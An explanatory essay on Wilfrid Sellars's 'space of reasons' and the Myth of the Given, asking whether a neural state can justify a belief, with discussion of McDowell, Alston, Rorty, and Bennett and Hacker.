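# Sellars's Space of Reasons and Whether Neural States Can Justify Beliefs

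## What is the space of reasons, and what is it contrasted with?

In the theory of knowledge, the space of reasons is a metaphor for the network of relations in which claims support, exclude or call for one another, and in which people can ask each other to justify what they say. The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars (1912–1989) introduced it in 1956, while explaining what it is to credit someone with knowledge. Later philosophers contrasted it with a "space of causes", the order of events as natural science describes and explains it. They used this contrast to object to a fairly common way of talking, in which a neuroscientist who is asked what justifies a belief points to a state of the believer's brain. According to the objection, a neural state (a state of the brain identified in physiological terms, such as a pattern of firing in visual cortex) may well cause a belief, but it is the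 wrong kind of thing to justify one.

The strength of the objection depends partly on what one contrasts the space of reasons with, and Sellars and his successors did not all choose the same contrast.

### Sellars's sentence

Sellars gave three lectures at the University of London on 1, 8 and 15 March 1956, under the title "The Myth of the Given". He published them that year as the essay "Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind". The philosopher Tyler Burge later called it "the most influential paper of the period", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars*. In the essay, Sellars argues against "the given", a supposed item of awareness that supports other knowledge without presupposing any.

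Sellars uses the phrase almost in passing in section 36 of *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind*. He has argued that when a man called Jones says "This is green", the remark expresses knowledge only if Jones also knows that such remarks are reliable signs of green things. A critic might reply that Jones would have needed earlier observations to learn this, and still earlier ones before those, without end. Sellars answers that the critic has misunderstood what we are doing when we say that Jones knows. We are not giving "an empirical description of that episode or state" but placing it "in the logical space of reasons", which he glosses as the space "of justifying and being able to justify what one says".

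An episode is something that happens at a time, such as Jones's noticing the colour of a tie. A state lasts, such as his knowing the shop's opening hours, which continues even while he is asleep. Sellars accepts that some episodes are knowings, and says outright that observings are. His point is about what we add when we call them knowings.

On the most natural reading, an empirical description of an episode gives the features that observers and instruments can detect, such as when it began, what preceded it and what it led to. For example, Jones's eyes turned to the left, and half a second later his lips formed the words "This is green". However many such details we added, we would not yet have said that Jones knows anything. Similarly, a film of a man signing a contract for a house may capture every movement of the pen, but someone who says "He has bought the house" goes beyond those movements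 to say something about what the man now owes and may claim.

Placing an episode in the space of reasons similarly credits Jones with a standing. He is entitled to say that the thing is green, others may take his word for it, and he has to answer for it if they object. Philosophers therefore call knowledge normative, meaning that it is a matter of what is correct, permitted or required, as opposed to what merely happens. (Sellars likened the attempt to analyse knowledge in wholly non-normative terms to the "naturalistic fallacy" in ethics.) The words "being able to" matter too, because Jones need not be defending his claim, or even speaking. As the philosopher John McDowell (2018) explains in *Sellars and the Space of Reasons*, the idea is only that if a knower stated what she knows, she would be entitled to the statement.

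Naozumi Mitani's *Locating the Space of Reasons* illustrates the difference this standing makes while explaining the work of Robert Brandom, another American philosopher who built on Sellars. A twenty-month-old toddler walks into a room and says "The house is on fire!" Her seven-year-old sister says it too. The sister understands that if the house is on fire the family has to get out, and when someone asks how she knows, she can reply that she saw flames in the kitchen. The toddler can do neither. The same flames might have prompted both children to make the same noise, but only the older sister has made a claim that she could defend or that someone else could use against her.

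Animals are a harder case, because a deer that runs from a wolf is responding to something that really is a reason to run, and its running seems to make sense. McDowell grants this, but he thinks the deer doesn't respond to the danger *as* a reason. To do that, it would have to be able to step back from its inclination to run and ask whether it ought to have that inclination. Sellars ties this ability to language, so only speakers are in his space of reasons.

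McDowell also objects, fairly, to Sellars's phrase "empirical description". Jones's wife can find out by watching and listening that Jones knows the tie is green, so her report of this seems empirical. If it states a fact, as Sellars agrees it does, it also seems to be a description. McDowell suggests reading the phrase in light of section 17 of the essay, where Sellars opposes "epistemic facts" to "natural facts". It then means the sort of description that natural science gives. This seems the best reading, and it fits Sellars's regard for science. In describing and explaining the world, he wrote, "science is the measure of all things". But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, he did not think that describing and explaining were the only things worth doing with words. People also need words for prescribing and forbidding.

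In section 36, Sellars mentions only knowledge, but the objection about neural states concerns the justification of beliefs, including beliefs that fall short of knowledge. McDowell shows that it is legitimate to extend the space of reasons to these beliefs. Elsewhere in the essay, Sellars applies the word "epistemic" to something's looking red to a person and to someone's thinking of a celestial city, neither of which is a case of knowing. Like knowledge, both are about something and present it as being a certain way, so they too belong in the space of reasons.

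### Where the causes came from

In the sentence, Sellars contrasts describing an episode with placing that same episode in the space of reasons. He does not mention causes. His wording allows a scientist to describe an episode and someone else to place it in the space of reasons.

Sellars's readers introduced the opposition between reasons and causes. Richard Rorty, in *Philosophy and the Mirror of Nature* (1979), contrasted the space of reasons with what he called "causal relations to objects". McDowell, in *Mind and World* (1994), contrasted it instead with the "realm of law", which Crispin Wright, in *Human Nature* (1996), describes as a domain of "causal-nomological connection" without purpose or meaning ("nomological" means relating to laws of nature). This contrast is now so closely identified with Sellars's idea that Mitani includes the realm of law in his opening statement of Sellars's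 thesis.

*Cogito and Homo sapiens*, a thesis chapter on McDowell's work, gives two reasons why he contrasted the space of reasons with law, where others contrasted it with causes. First, he took from Bertrand Russell the view that natural science organizes the world by law-governed processes, and that the notion of a cause plays a much smaller part in science than philosophers suppose. Second, he thought it at least debatable whether causes are found only outside the space of reasons. If a woman takes an umbrella because she believes it will rain, her belief is her reason, and it also seems to cause her action. Defining the two spaces as reasons on one side and causes on the other rules out this possibility before anyone has examined it.

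In the 2018 paper, McDowell loosens the contrast between the space of reasons and the realm of law. He corrects the impression, left by his earlier book, that there are only two ways to make sense of anything, by reasons or by laws. Biologists and physicists do not obviously explain things in the same way, and he sees no need to treat their explanations as a single kind. The contrast requires only that placing something in the space of reasons differs from every other way of making it intelligible.

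The choice of label affects how much seems to follow without further argument. If we treat the two spaces as separate territories, we can easily object that no neural state can be a reason, because neural states are causes and causes belong to the other territory. Sellars's sentence alone supports only a weaker conclusion, that a person who describes a neural state in physiological terms has not yet said whether it justifies anything. This leaves open whether the same state might also have a place among reasons under another description, so a philosopher who wants the stronger conclusion needs further premises.

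"Space of causes" is still a useful name for the order of events that science describes, as long as we don't treat the name as an argument.

### Two questions in one "why"

The metaphor of the space of reasons draws on a familiar distinction between two ways of finding something intelligible, which McDowell (2000) describes in a Münster lecture in *Reason and Nature*. One way is to set it among the considerations for and against it, as people do when they make sense of an action. The other is the way of the natural sciences, which may, for instance, bring it under a lawlike generalization.

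In ordinary English, we use "why" to ask about both causes and reasons. Suppose a woman believes that the bridge near her house is unsafe, and a neighbour asks, "Why does she believe that?" One answer is that her uncle frightened her with stories about the bridge when she was six. Another is that engineers have found cracks in two of the piers. The first answer gives the cause of her belief, and the second gives support for it. The uncle's stories might have caused the belief without being any evidence for it, and the cracks are evidence that the bridge is unsafe even if she has never heard of them. Sometimes one answer gives both the cause and the support, as when she believes the bridge is unsafe because she read the engineers' report.

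The word "belief" can mean either a state of a person or what that person believes. Suppose a woman believes that a bridge is unsafe. Her belief, in the first sense, is a state she may have been in since childhood and might lose tomorrow. In the second sense, it is what she believes, *that the bridge is unsafe*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars* calls this the content of the belief. Philosophers call it propositional content, and it is what makes the belief true or false. Her neighbour can believe the same thing, although their states are separate. States begin, end and have causes, while contents imply or contradict one another. If the bridge is unsafe, it is not true that it is safe for lorries, and this would be so even if nobody had ever thought about it. People are usually talking about contents when they say that one belief supports another, and about a state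 when they ask what caused a belief.

A related distinction applies to justification. Suppose the woman has now read the engineers' report and accepts it. She has excellent reasons to think the bridge is unsafe. Epistemologists (philosophers who study knowledge) call this *propositional* justification. But suppose she still believes it entirely because of her uncle's stories, and would have done so even if the engineers had found the piers in perfect order. Then she lacks *doxastic* justification, which requires holding a belief because of one's good reasons for it. The link between a belief and the reasons for which a person holds it is called the basing relation.

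That "because" makes it hard to keep the two questions separate. Her history is irrelevant to whether the report supports her belief, but whether she believes it *on the basis of* the report looks very much like a question about what produces or sustains her state of mind. A fact about causes, perhaps even a fact about her brain, could be relevant to that question.

### The visitor to the university

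Some who press the objection say that a neuroscientist who offers a neural state as a justification commits a category mistake. The term comes from the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who explained it in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) with a story about a visitor to Oxford or Cambridge who is shown the colleges, libraries, playing fields, museums and offices, and then asks where the university is.

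The visitor is looking for the university as if it were another building, when it is the way the buildings he has seen are organized. If he were looking for a library in the wrong street, better directions would help. But he has treated something of one logical type as though it belonged to another, and more sightseeing won't help until he sees this. The neuroscientist is accused of the same sort of mistake, on the grounds that one could search among the events in a brain indefinitely without finding a justification.

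### Jones, the tie and neural state N

Sellars's Jones can serve as the test case, with a few additions. Jones is in a shop, in good daylight, looking at a green tie. He says "This is green" and believes it. A physiologist recording Jones's brain activity identifies a pattern of firing in his visual cortex, neural state N, which caused him to say this. Her record gives the location of the cells, the timing and rate of their firing, and the chain of events from his eyes to his mouth. The example assumes that everything in the record is correct.

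If the shopkeeper asks Jones how he knows the colour, Jones will say that he can see it, or that the light is good. He will not mention the neural state N, since he has never heard of it, yet without N he would have said nothing. The question is whether N helps justify his belief about the colour and, if so, how.

N, the firing of the cells, is different from the proposition that N is occurring. The physiologist could reason that N is occurring in Jones and that N hardly ever occurs in him unless something green is in view, so there is probably something green in front of him. This is a good argument, but its premise is the proposition *that N is occurring*, which she believes and could cite if a colleague challenged her. Jones has no such premise, because he has only N itself.

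## Why did Sellars deny that a bare sensation can justify a belief?

Sellars denied that a sensation of green can by itself entitle Jones to believe that the tie he is looking at is green. On the view Sellars rejected, the sensation is enough because the colour is simply there before Jones. He doesn't have to infer anything, from a premise about his neurons or from anything else, and his other beliefs about the tie can rest on the sensation.

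In the first half of the twentieth century, many philosophers held a detailed version of this view, called sense-datum theory. A round penny looks elliptical from an angle, and C. D. Broad found it hard to understand why it should look elliptical rather than some other shape unless something elliptical was before the mind. Sense-datum theorists called such a thing a sense datum, or sense content, and held that people are directly aware of it. Sellars opens his 1956 essay by attacking their theory, as a first step towards attacking the given in every form. He does not dispute the ordinary thought that Jones sees the colour of the tie without having to work it out.

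### Three claims that cannot all be true

Sellars begins with the difference between things and facts. A red patch is a thing (philosophers call it a particular), while *that the patch is red* is a fact. According to the theory, people sense patches but know only facts. The theorist therefore has to decide whether sensing is a kind of knowing. If it isn't, a person could sense red patches without learning anything. If it is, sensing must include awareness of a fact about the patch, and we can ask how people become capable of that awareness.

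In section 6 of the essay, Sellars sets out three propositions that the classical theorists were inclined to accept together. In slightly simpler words, they are:

- A. Anyone who senses a red sense content knows, without inference, that it is red.
- B. Nobody has to learn to sense sense contents.
- C. People do have to learn to know that something is thus and so.

Any two of these claims rule out the third. Suppose a newborn baby is looking at a red blanket. If sensing doesn't have to be learned, she senses red. If anyone who senses red thereby knows that something is red, she knows it too. But then she has classified something as red before learning anything, which C rules out.

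A theorist who gives up A can still say that the baby has the sensation, but not that having it amounts to knowledge. Sellars allows that the sensation might still be necessary for knowledge, even logically so. Giving up B means that people need training before they can have sense data, which then have little to do with the tickles, itches and afterimages that theorists usually gave as everyday examples. Giving up C means accepting that the baby can sort things under general headings without being taught. Sellars says only that this would do violence to the "nominalistic proclivities" of empiricists, by which he seems to mean their view that people acquire general ideas such as *red* through experience rather than being born with them.

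Some theorists could accept that last consequence. Vinci (2017), in *The Missing Argument in Sellars's Case against Classical Sense Datum Theory*, points out that Sellars moves without argument from classifying a thing to knowing something about it, even though people can misclassify things, as when someone judges a mule to be a horse. Vinci repairs the argument by adding that anyone who knows a thing to be red also judges it to be red, and by changing C to the claim that people have to learn to judge. The resulting four claims are also inconsistent. But a philosopher might hold that the mind can be directly aware of properties such as redness from the start, so that awareness of facts takes no training. Sellars rejects this view too, but according to Vinci he never gives his argument against it in the essay, and readers have to reconstruct one with help from an earlier paper.

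The triad also proves less than Sellars eventually wants. The easiest way to resolve it is to give up A, as he does, and conclude that a bare sensation is not knowledge. It doesn't follow that a sensation cannot *justify* a belief, because something might support a belief without being knowledge. For example, cracks in a bridge seem to support the belief that it is unsafe. Sellars could reply that what supports the belief is the proposition that there are cracks, not the cracks themselves, but he needs a further argument for that.

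### The sense datum as a mongrel

In section 7, Sellars explains how able philosophers came to hold all three claims. He calls the concept of a sense datum a "mongrel" because it combines two ideas with different origins.

One idea came from attempts to explain perception scientifically. People sometimes have an experience just like that of seeing a red triangle when the object in front of them is neither red nor triangular, or when nothing is there. To explain what these cases share with seeing a real red triangle, philosophers posited a sensation that occurs in all of them and that red triangles usually cause. A baby or an animal could have this sensation, and the explanation doesn't require the sensation to be knowledge of anything.

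The other idea came from the search for secure foundations. Jones might think he sees that a tie is green and be wrong, and he could not tell from the experience itself. If we can never identify the mistaken cases by inspecting them, it may seem too risky to rest all empirical knowledge on seeing ordinary objects. Sellars thinks hardly anyone would accept this reasoning if it were stated plainly. Most people would say instead that knowledge does rest on seeings of a kind that can go wrong. But the philosophers who worried about the risk looked for inner episodes that were already knowledge and could not go wrong.

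Sellars thought sensations were unsuited to justifying beliefs because they cannot be true or false. A headache, for example, is not right or wrong about anything. Sensations had seemed suitable because it makes no sense to call one false, but for Sellars this should have counted against them, since an experience that cannot be false cannot be true either. The phrase "sensation of a red triangle" added to the confusion because it looks grammatically like "thought of a celestial city", and the thought does have content.

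Sellars accepts that there are sensations, but he gives them only the explanatory role. James O'Shea (2018) sums up the resulting account of perception in *Inferentialism, Naturalism, and the Ought-To-Bes of Perceptual Cognition*. Jones's judgement that the tie is green is a response that uses concepts. Green things reliably cause it, and sensations mediate it "causally (not epistemically)". The sensation therefore helps explain why Jones says "This is green", but it is not part of his grounds for saying it. Later writers understandably came to think the same of neural state N.

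### Independence and efficacy

A given has to meet two requirements, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls epistemic independence and epistemic efficacy. A state is epistemically independent if its status as knowledge or as justified does not depend on inferential connections with other states. It is epistemically efficacious if it can provide epistemic support to other states. In outline, Sellars argues that no state can meet both requirements. The encyclopedia reconstructs his argument in thirteen steps, which fall into four groups.

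Steps 1 to 3 are definitions. They include the doctrine of the given, which holds that all empirical knowledge either is, or rests on, knowledge that is both independent and efficacious. Step 2 defines efficacy in terms of inference, including "material" inferences, which depend on what the words mean and not just on logical form. An example is the inference from "It is raining" to "The street will be wet".

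Steps 4 and 5 rule out bare sensations as justification for beliefs. Inference relates only items with propositional form, that is, claims that something is so. We can infer that the patch is coloured from *the patch is green*, but we can infer nothing from the patch itself, because it isn't a claim. A sense datum is therefore not efficacious. The reasoning is sound given the definition in step 2, but a philosopher who thinks an experience can support a belief other than by inference will reject that definition.

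Steps 6 to 9 concern states that do have propositional form. If a person reaches such a state by inference, it is plainly not independent (step 6). States that a person reaches without inference still presuppose other empirical knowledge (step 7). Because presupposition is itself an inferential relation (step 8), these states are not independent either (step 9).

Steps 10 to 13 combine the results. Every cognition either has propositional form or lacks it, and those that have it are either inferred or not. No cognition of any of these three kinds meets both demands. The conclusion is only that it is "reasonable to believe" that no item of empirical knowledge can serve as a given.

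That caution is due to step 7, which rests on an examination of cases. One important case is knowledge of how things look, which seems safer than knowledge of how they are. Sellars discusses it through a story about John, who sells neckties and has only ever looked at things in standard conditions. After electric lighting is installed in his shop, he offers a customer a green tie. The customer takes him outside, where the tie is blue. John wonders whether electricity changes the colour of ties, rejects the idea, and learns to say indoors that the tie *looks* green. On Sellars's account, saying this ascribes to one's experience the claim that the tie is green, without endorsing the claim. John can say it only because he already knows what it is for a tie to be green and which kind of light to trust, so knowing how a thing looks requires knowing a good deal else.

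In *Sellars and the "Myth of the Given"*, William Alston (2002) replies that John's story shows only that the *concept* of looking green depends on the concept of being green. The concept of a digestive tract depends on the concept of digestion, but digestion itself doesn't require concepts. Something can look like a mango to a person who has never heard of mangoes. Alston seems right about the look itself, but step 7 is about John's knowledge *that* the tie looks green, and he couldn't know this without the concept of looking green.

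Arguing by cases has a more serious problem. Alston's *What's Wrong with Immediate Knowledge?* (1983) observes that endlessly many things might make a belief knowledge without help from other beliefs. Some philosophers have proposed direct experience of what the belief is about. Others have proposed the belief's reliable origin or, in special cases such as "I feel relieved", simply its truth. Refuting these proposals one at a time cannot show that there are no others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts this and describes the argument as a significant challenge that moves the burden of proof to defenders of a given.

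Step 8 is weaker still, and the encyclopedia marks it as an assumption. Alston distinguishes what a belief needs in order to exist from what makes it knowledge. Perhaps nobody could believe that she feels tired without knowing something about how tired people behave, because otherwise she would lack the concept of tiredness. It doesn't follow that this knowledge is her ground for thinking that she is tired. Alston compares the mistake to arguing that, because I need vocal cords to make a spoken request, having them is part of what justifies the request. If he is right, John's knowledge about lighting might be necessary for his belief that the tie looks green without supporting it. The belief would then still be independent in the sense that matters.

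Sellars's own text also seems to conflict with step 8. In section 32, he says that the Myth of the Given includes the assumption that knowledge which presupposes other knowledge must be inferential. O'Shea resolves this by separating how a person arrives at a belief from what gives the belief its standing. Jones doesn't infer that the tie is green, so his knowledge is non-inferential, but its standing depends on an inference that is available to support it if someone asks. O'Shea finds the same double view in Sellars's later work. In a discussion in the early 1970s, Sellars said he was arguing, "in effect", that all justification is inferential, although in the lecture itself he had called it implausible that all justification follows the usual patterns of inference.

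This distinction removes the contradiction, but step 8 still needs support. Sellars has to show that the knowledge Jones presupposes is part of what gives his report its standing, and not just a requirement for having the concept of green. He tries to show this in part VIII of the essay, *Does Empirical Knowledge Have a Foundation?* (1956), where Jones appears.

### Jones and the thermometer

When Jones says "This is green", other people may take his word for it, although he hasn't inferred it from anything. Sellars asks what gives Jones's report this authority.

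Some philosophers had answered that Jones is correctly following the rules for the words "this", "is" and "green". Sellars argues that this answer still depends on the given. To follow a rule, a person must know or believe that the circumstances are ones in which it applies. Regularity alone isn't enough, since thunder regularly comes after lightning without following a rule. So before Jones could apply the rule for "green", he would need to be aware that the tie was green, and this wordless awareness would have to justify itself.

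Sellars then tries an account that doesn't require prior awareness: Jones's remark expresses knowledge if it comes from a settled tendency to say "This is green" when he looks at a green thing in standard conditions. The philosopher H. H. Price had criticized such an account as the "thermometer view", because it treats an observer as an instrument that gives the right reading. Epistemologists would now call it a form of reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. Sellars rejects the account in this form but tries to revise it to meet two requirements.

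The hurdle of authority is fairly low. On the thermometer view, Jones's report can have authority only because other people can infer from his making it that something green is present. Sellars accepts this and adds that a report can be correct without being a right action, because it can belong to a general way of behaving that a community of speakers can reasonably encourage. A good thermometer would clear this hurdle, or at least the part that doesn't involve language.

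Sellars calls the hurdle of *recognized* authority "the decisive one". For Jones's report "This is green" to express knowledge, Jones himself must in some sense recognize its authority, which even an accurate thermometer cannot do for its readings. The report's authority lies in the inference from his saying "This is green" to the presence of something green, so he must be able to draw that inference. He therefore needs the concepts of green, of saying "This is green" and of standard conditions, and he must know that such remarks reliably indicate green things in those conditions.

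In later lectures that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Sellars used the example of a red apple to spell out the reasoning available to Jones. Jones has just thought out loud "Lo! Here is a red apple", and nothing in the situation counts against this. From these facts, he may conclude that the apple is very probably there. He needn't go through this reasoning every time he sees an apple, but he must be able to.

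If this is right, Sellars has the support he needs for step 8, because Jones's general knowledge contributes to the authority of his report. But must Jones recognize that authority? Thermometers and parrots don't settle the question. Thermometers have no concepts, and O'Shea quotes Brandom's point that a parrot trained to say "That's red" doesn't treat this as ruling out "That's green". The parrot's failure shows only that a speaker has to understand what she is saying. A better test is a four-year-old who understands colour words and gets colours right, but has never thought about her own reliability. Most people would say she knows that the tie is green, but Sellars seems committed to denying it.

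Alston calls this kind of argument "Level Ascent", because it makes knowledge of an ordinary fact depend on a higher-level belief about one's own beliefs. He complains that Sellars "just lays it down" that the speaker must recognize the authority of what she says. This is slightly unfair. In section 32, while describing the traditional picture, Sellars says that a statement may express conviction but can hardly express knowledge if nothing connects the making of it with its authority. That demand is reasonable, and it excludes lucky guesses. However, a reliable habit already provides a connection. The child says "This is green" because there is a green thing in front of her, and that is also why other people can take her word for it. Sellars needs a further reason to think she must *know* about the connection, and he doesn't give one in the essay.

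In his 2002 paper, Alston suggests that Sellars confused being justified in a belief with the activity of justifying it. Justifying a belief to someone requires producing reasons, but it doesn't follow that a person must be able to produce reasons to be justified. Sellars's phrase "being able to justify what one says" makes the two easy to confuse.

Defenders of Sellars have tried to make the requirement less demanding. According to O'Shea, Jones's knowledge of his own reliability is implicit, and the inference from it typically comes up only when someone questions his reliability in the circumstances. Brandom relaxes the requirement further by letting someone else vouch for the speaker, so the child's mother could supply the inference that the child cannot. McDowell goes further still and holds that seeing the tie can be warrant enough, even with no inference available to support it. O'Shea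 reports McDowell's "disappointment" on concluding that Sellars makes perceptual knowledge depend on inferential support at all.

Sellars's requirement is most convincing as an account of the status of a speaker who can answer for what she says. The four-year-old at least partly lacks this status. But if "knowledge" also covers something less demanding, which the child has, then Sellars has not shown that all observational knowledge depends on other knowledge.

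### The regress and Jones's past

If Jones must know that his reports are reliable, he presumably learned this on occasions when he said "This is green" and saw that he was right. But by Sellars's own rule, he could know that he was right only if he already knew his reports were reliable. This is the endless regress that Sellars's critic had in mind, and it would require more prior learning than anyone could have done.

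Sellars replies in section 37 by distinguishing what Jones knows now from what he knew then. To know today that the tie is green, Jones must know today that his colour reports are reliable and be able to cite past cases as evidence. So he must now know that on various occasions he said "This is green" in front of green things, but he need not have known it at the time. When he was two, he may have said "green" at the sight of a frog merely because his parents had trained him to. This remark was "superficially like" his later reports, but it did not express knowledge. Because Jones's present knowledge doesn't require earlier knowledge, the regress doesn't start.

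For comparison, a woman who has studied music may realize that a lullaby she remembers from infancy was in a minor key. She now knows something about her past that she could not have known at the time.

Sellars ends his reply by referring the reader back to section 19, where he says that a person acquires habits of response one by one over a long period, but has the concept of green only by having "a whole battery of concepts" to which it belongs. The person has the knowledge once enough of these habits are in place and properly connected. *The Space of Motivations, Experience, and the Categorial Given* (Jacob Rump, 2023) quotes a defence of this view from Willem deVries and Timm Triplett's commentary on Sellars's essay. They argue that the abilities that make up our knowledge are not cognitive individually, but have cognitive properties when arranged in the right way. In their view, anyone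 who insists that each ability must already have a cognitive standing of its own is assuming the given from the start.

This stops the regress as the critic stated it, because Jones's present knowledge doesn't require any past knowledge, and it isn't paradoxical for a capacity to emerge only when its parts are in place.

Sellars says that Jones "now knows, thus remembers" the past facts that are evidence of his reliability, but very few people remember what they said about frogs at the age of two. Even if Jones did remember, he would be relying on his memory, and Sellars holds that memory beliefs, like perceptual ones, count as knowledge only if the person knows them to be reliable. In practice Jones would cite more recent cases, along with what his parents and the shopkeeper have told him, and he would rely on his eyes and ears to know about these too. So he no longer needs an endless series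 of earlier observations, but his present beliefs about particular cases and his present belief in his own reliability support each other, which a critic may fairly call a circle.

Rump also questions how Jones's early responses could later provide material for knowledge if they were merely effects of what was in front of him. They must have contributed something, or Jones's system of beliefs would have nothing to do with green things. But if they contributed too much, they would amount to the given that Sellars rejected. According to Rump, Sellars himself was dissatisfied with his treatment of the regress by 1977. In a lecture called "The Lever of Archimedes", he tried to describe what concept of red a child has before she can distinguish *is red* from *looks red*. The philosopher Roderick Firth had held that this primitive concept applies to her experiences, but Sellars held that it is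 a concept of red as a kind of stuff that she will later think physical objects are made of.

In the same lecture, Sellars restated the myth in what he thought was perhaps its most basic form, the principle that if a person is directly aware of something that belongs to a certain category, she is aware of it *as* belonging to that category. The child can respond to redness without grasping what sort of thing redness is, much as someone can be aware of a whale without being aware of it as a mammal. Rump accepts that a single experience doesn't supply general knowledge of this kind. But drawing on the phenomenologist Edmund Husserl, he argues that early experience does more than causally affect the child, even before she has language. Sellars's revised account says more about where the child starts but doesn't change the mutual support among Jones's adult beliefs.

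### A self-correcting enterprise

Sellars defended that mutual support. In section 38, he says he doesn't want to deny that empirical knowledge has a foundation, since this would put it "in a box with rumors and hoaxes". Observation reports do support other beliefs in a way that other beliefs don't support them. Jones infers that the tie will go with his jacket partly from the fact that it is green, and he doesn't infer that it is green from anything. But observation reports also rest, in "another logical dimension", on general knowledge, such as Jones's knowledge that he can tell colours in this light. The metaphor of a foundation hides this because it suggests that support runs in only one direction.

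Sellars objects to the metaphor mainly because it is static. It seems to leave a choice between picturing knowledge as an elephant standing on a tortoise, which raises the question of what holds up the tortoise, and picturing it as a great serpent with its tail in its mouth, which raises the question of where it begins. Sellars rejects both pictures. He writes that empirical knowledge is rational because it is "a self-correcting enterprise", in which people can question any claim, but not all claims at once.

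Jones's case shows how general beliefs and particular reports can each be used to correct the other. If he learns that the shop has put in tinted lamps, his general knowledge about lighting gives him reason to withdraw his report about the tie. If other people and later inspection keep contradicting his reports, he has reason to give up the general belief that he is good at telling colours, and he might discover that he is colour-blind. Each time, he relies on some beliefs while revising others, and he can later question the beliefs he relied on.

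Jones's beliefs about his eyesight and about the tie could both turn out to be wrong, which answers part of the charge of circularity. Two beliefs that only supported each other would survive anything that happened. But consistent revision is not enough, since a novelist can revise a plot until it is consistent without learning anything about the world. Jones's revisions are different because he keeps making reports he did not choose to make, and because green things tend to cause him to say "This is green". The thermometer view was therefore right that observational knowledge requires a causal connection. Sellars added that Jones must know about the connection and can be called on to defend it.

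## Is it a category mistake to say that a neural state justifies a belief?

Sellars argued that a bare sensation is not a claim, so nothing follows from it. His reasoning extends easily to neural state N, the pattern of firing in Jones's visual cortex. N, as the physiologist describes it, seems even less like a claim than a sensation does, because the firing of cells is neither true nor false.

To conclude from this that N cannot justify Jones's belief about the tie, a philosopher needs three premises:

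1. *The content premise.* Only something with propositional content can justify a belief.
2. *The no-derivation premise.* A physiological description gives a state no content or correctness, and nobody can derive any from it.
3. *The one-description premise.* What a neural state can justify depends only on its physiological description.

The conclusion is that no neural state can justify a belief.

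The argument is valid, meaning that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. Suppose N did justify Jones's belief. By the content premise, N would need to have content. By the one-description premise, anything N needs to justify the belief must be in its physiological description or follow from it. But by the no-derivation premise, content is not in the description and does not follow from it. So N does not justify the belief, and the same reasoning applies to any other neural state.

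The argument needs the one-description premise, which is easy to overlook because it sounds like a harmless reminder of what a neural state is. Without it, the other two premises show only that no state justifies a belief *in virtue of its physiology*. A parallel argument about train tickets has the same gap. Only something valid for the journey will get a passenger through the barrier. A chemist analysing the paper and ink wouldn't mention validity, and nobody could work it out from the analysis. Both statements are true, yet tickets get people through barriers because the paper the chemist analysed is also a ticket issued by a railway company. To prove that tickets don't work, we would have to add the false premise that a piece of paper can do at the barrier only what its chemistry explains.

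Nobody issues neural states, so the comparison doesn't show that the one-description premise is false as well. Whether it is false depends largely on whether a thought can be a brain process. Philosophers also dispute the other premises. Some think that an experience or a reliable process can justify a belief without having propositional content, and others hope to derive norms from natural facts.

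The objection is compatible with treating facts about brains as evidence. When a radiologist finds a dark patch on a scan and diagnoses a stroke, her reason is the proposition *that there is a dark patch*, which has content and which she believes. Courts can reason the same way. Levy (2014), in *Is Neurolaw Conceptually Confused?*, discusses brain lesions that make it significantly more likely that a defendant has a disorder of control. He is replying to Michael Pardo and Dennis Patterson, who think much talk about brains in law is confused but agree with him that such evidence may be relevant.

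The objection is also compatible with brains causing beliefs. Someone who raises it can accept that N made Jones believe that the tie is green, and that Jones would have no beliefs without a brain.

### Rorty on Locke

In *Philosophy and the Mirror of Nature*, Rorty accused John Locke of confusing explanation with justification. Locke described how objects act on the senses and produce ideas in the mind, much as a seal leaves its mark in wax. According to Rorty, Locke expected to learn what we are entitled to believe by explaining where our ideas come from.

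Rorty thought the confusion came from picturing knowledge as a relation between a person and an object. On that picture, a person seems to know an object once it has affected him in the right way, so an account of how it affected him seems to justify his claim to know it. But if knowledge is knowledge *that* something is so, being affected by an object is not yet knowledge. For example, a burglar's boot may leave a print in a flower bed, but the flower bed isn't justified in believing that there was a burglar. A detective may be justified in believing it if she sees the print and draws the right conclusion.

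The charge is somewhat unfair to Locke, who also asked about justification. In the last book of his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, he says that we should believe what is merely probable in proportion to how well it agrees with our own experience and the testimony of others, both of which are grounds for belief. But even if Rorty misjudged Locke, other people do make the mistake he described. A neuroscientist would make it if she thought that tracing the causes of Jones's belief was enough to show that it was justified.

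Rorty's distinction gives some support to the no-derivation premise, since a causal history doesn't by itself include a judgment about whether the belief is justified. It doesn't support the one-description premise, because explanation and justification can be different questions even if the same event belongs in the answers to both. For example, a woman who believes a bridge is unsafe because she read the engineers' report can cite her reading of it both to explain her belief and to defend it.

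### Believing belongs to people

In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), the neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker object to something slightly different. They argue that it makes no sense to say that a brain believes, infers or decides anything. In their view, people do these things, and their brains make it possible. According to a review of the book, their targets include Francis Crick, who wrote that the brain believes things, Colin Blakemore, who wrote that it knows things, and Antonio Damasio, who wrote that it makes decisions.

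Bennett and Hacker call the error the "mereological fallacy", after mereology, the study of parts and wholes. In *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle* (2006), they compare it to saying that an aeroplane's engines fly. The whole aeroplane flies, even though flying is entirely mechanical. They acknowledge that not every psychological word works like this, because a leg can hurt and a head can itch. They therefore need a particular reason for saying that only a whole person or animal can believe something.

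Bennett and Hacker argue that the concept of belief is tied to the behaviour that shows it. If a small child sees the cat run under the sofa and goes to look for it, we can say that she thinks the cat is there. A piece of her cortex cannot go and look, or seem puzzled when there is no cat. Bennett and Hacker accept that people often believe things without showing it, but they hold that it makes sense to ascribe a belief only to something that *could* show it, and that no part of a brain could.

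They also deny that brains contain information in the way that books do. They argue that a code requires conventions that its writers and readers agree on, and that there are no such conventions for neurons. We can learn the age of a tree from the rings in its trunk, but nobody has written the age there in code. If this is right, the physiologist can learn from N that something green is probably in front of Jones, even though N has no content. But this definition of a code seems too narrow, because biologists usefully talk about a genetic code although nobody agreed to its conventions.

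Even if Jones believes the tie is green and his brain does not, his believing it may still be a state of his brain. Similarly, it is a woman who is pregnant, not her womb, but her pregnancy is largely a matter of what is happening in her womb. Bennett and Hacker themselves write that their reasons for denying that the brain is the *subject* of psychological attributes were never meant to show that none of these attributes is located there.

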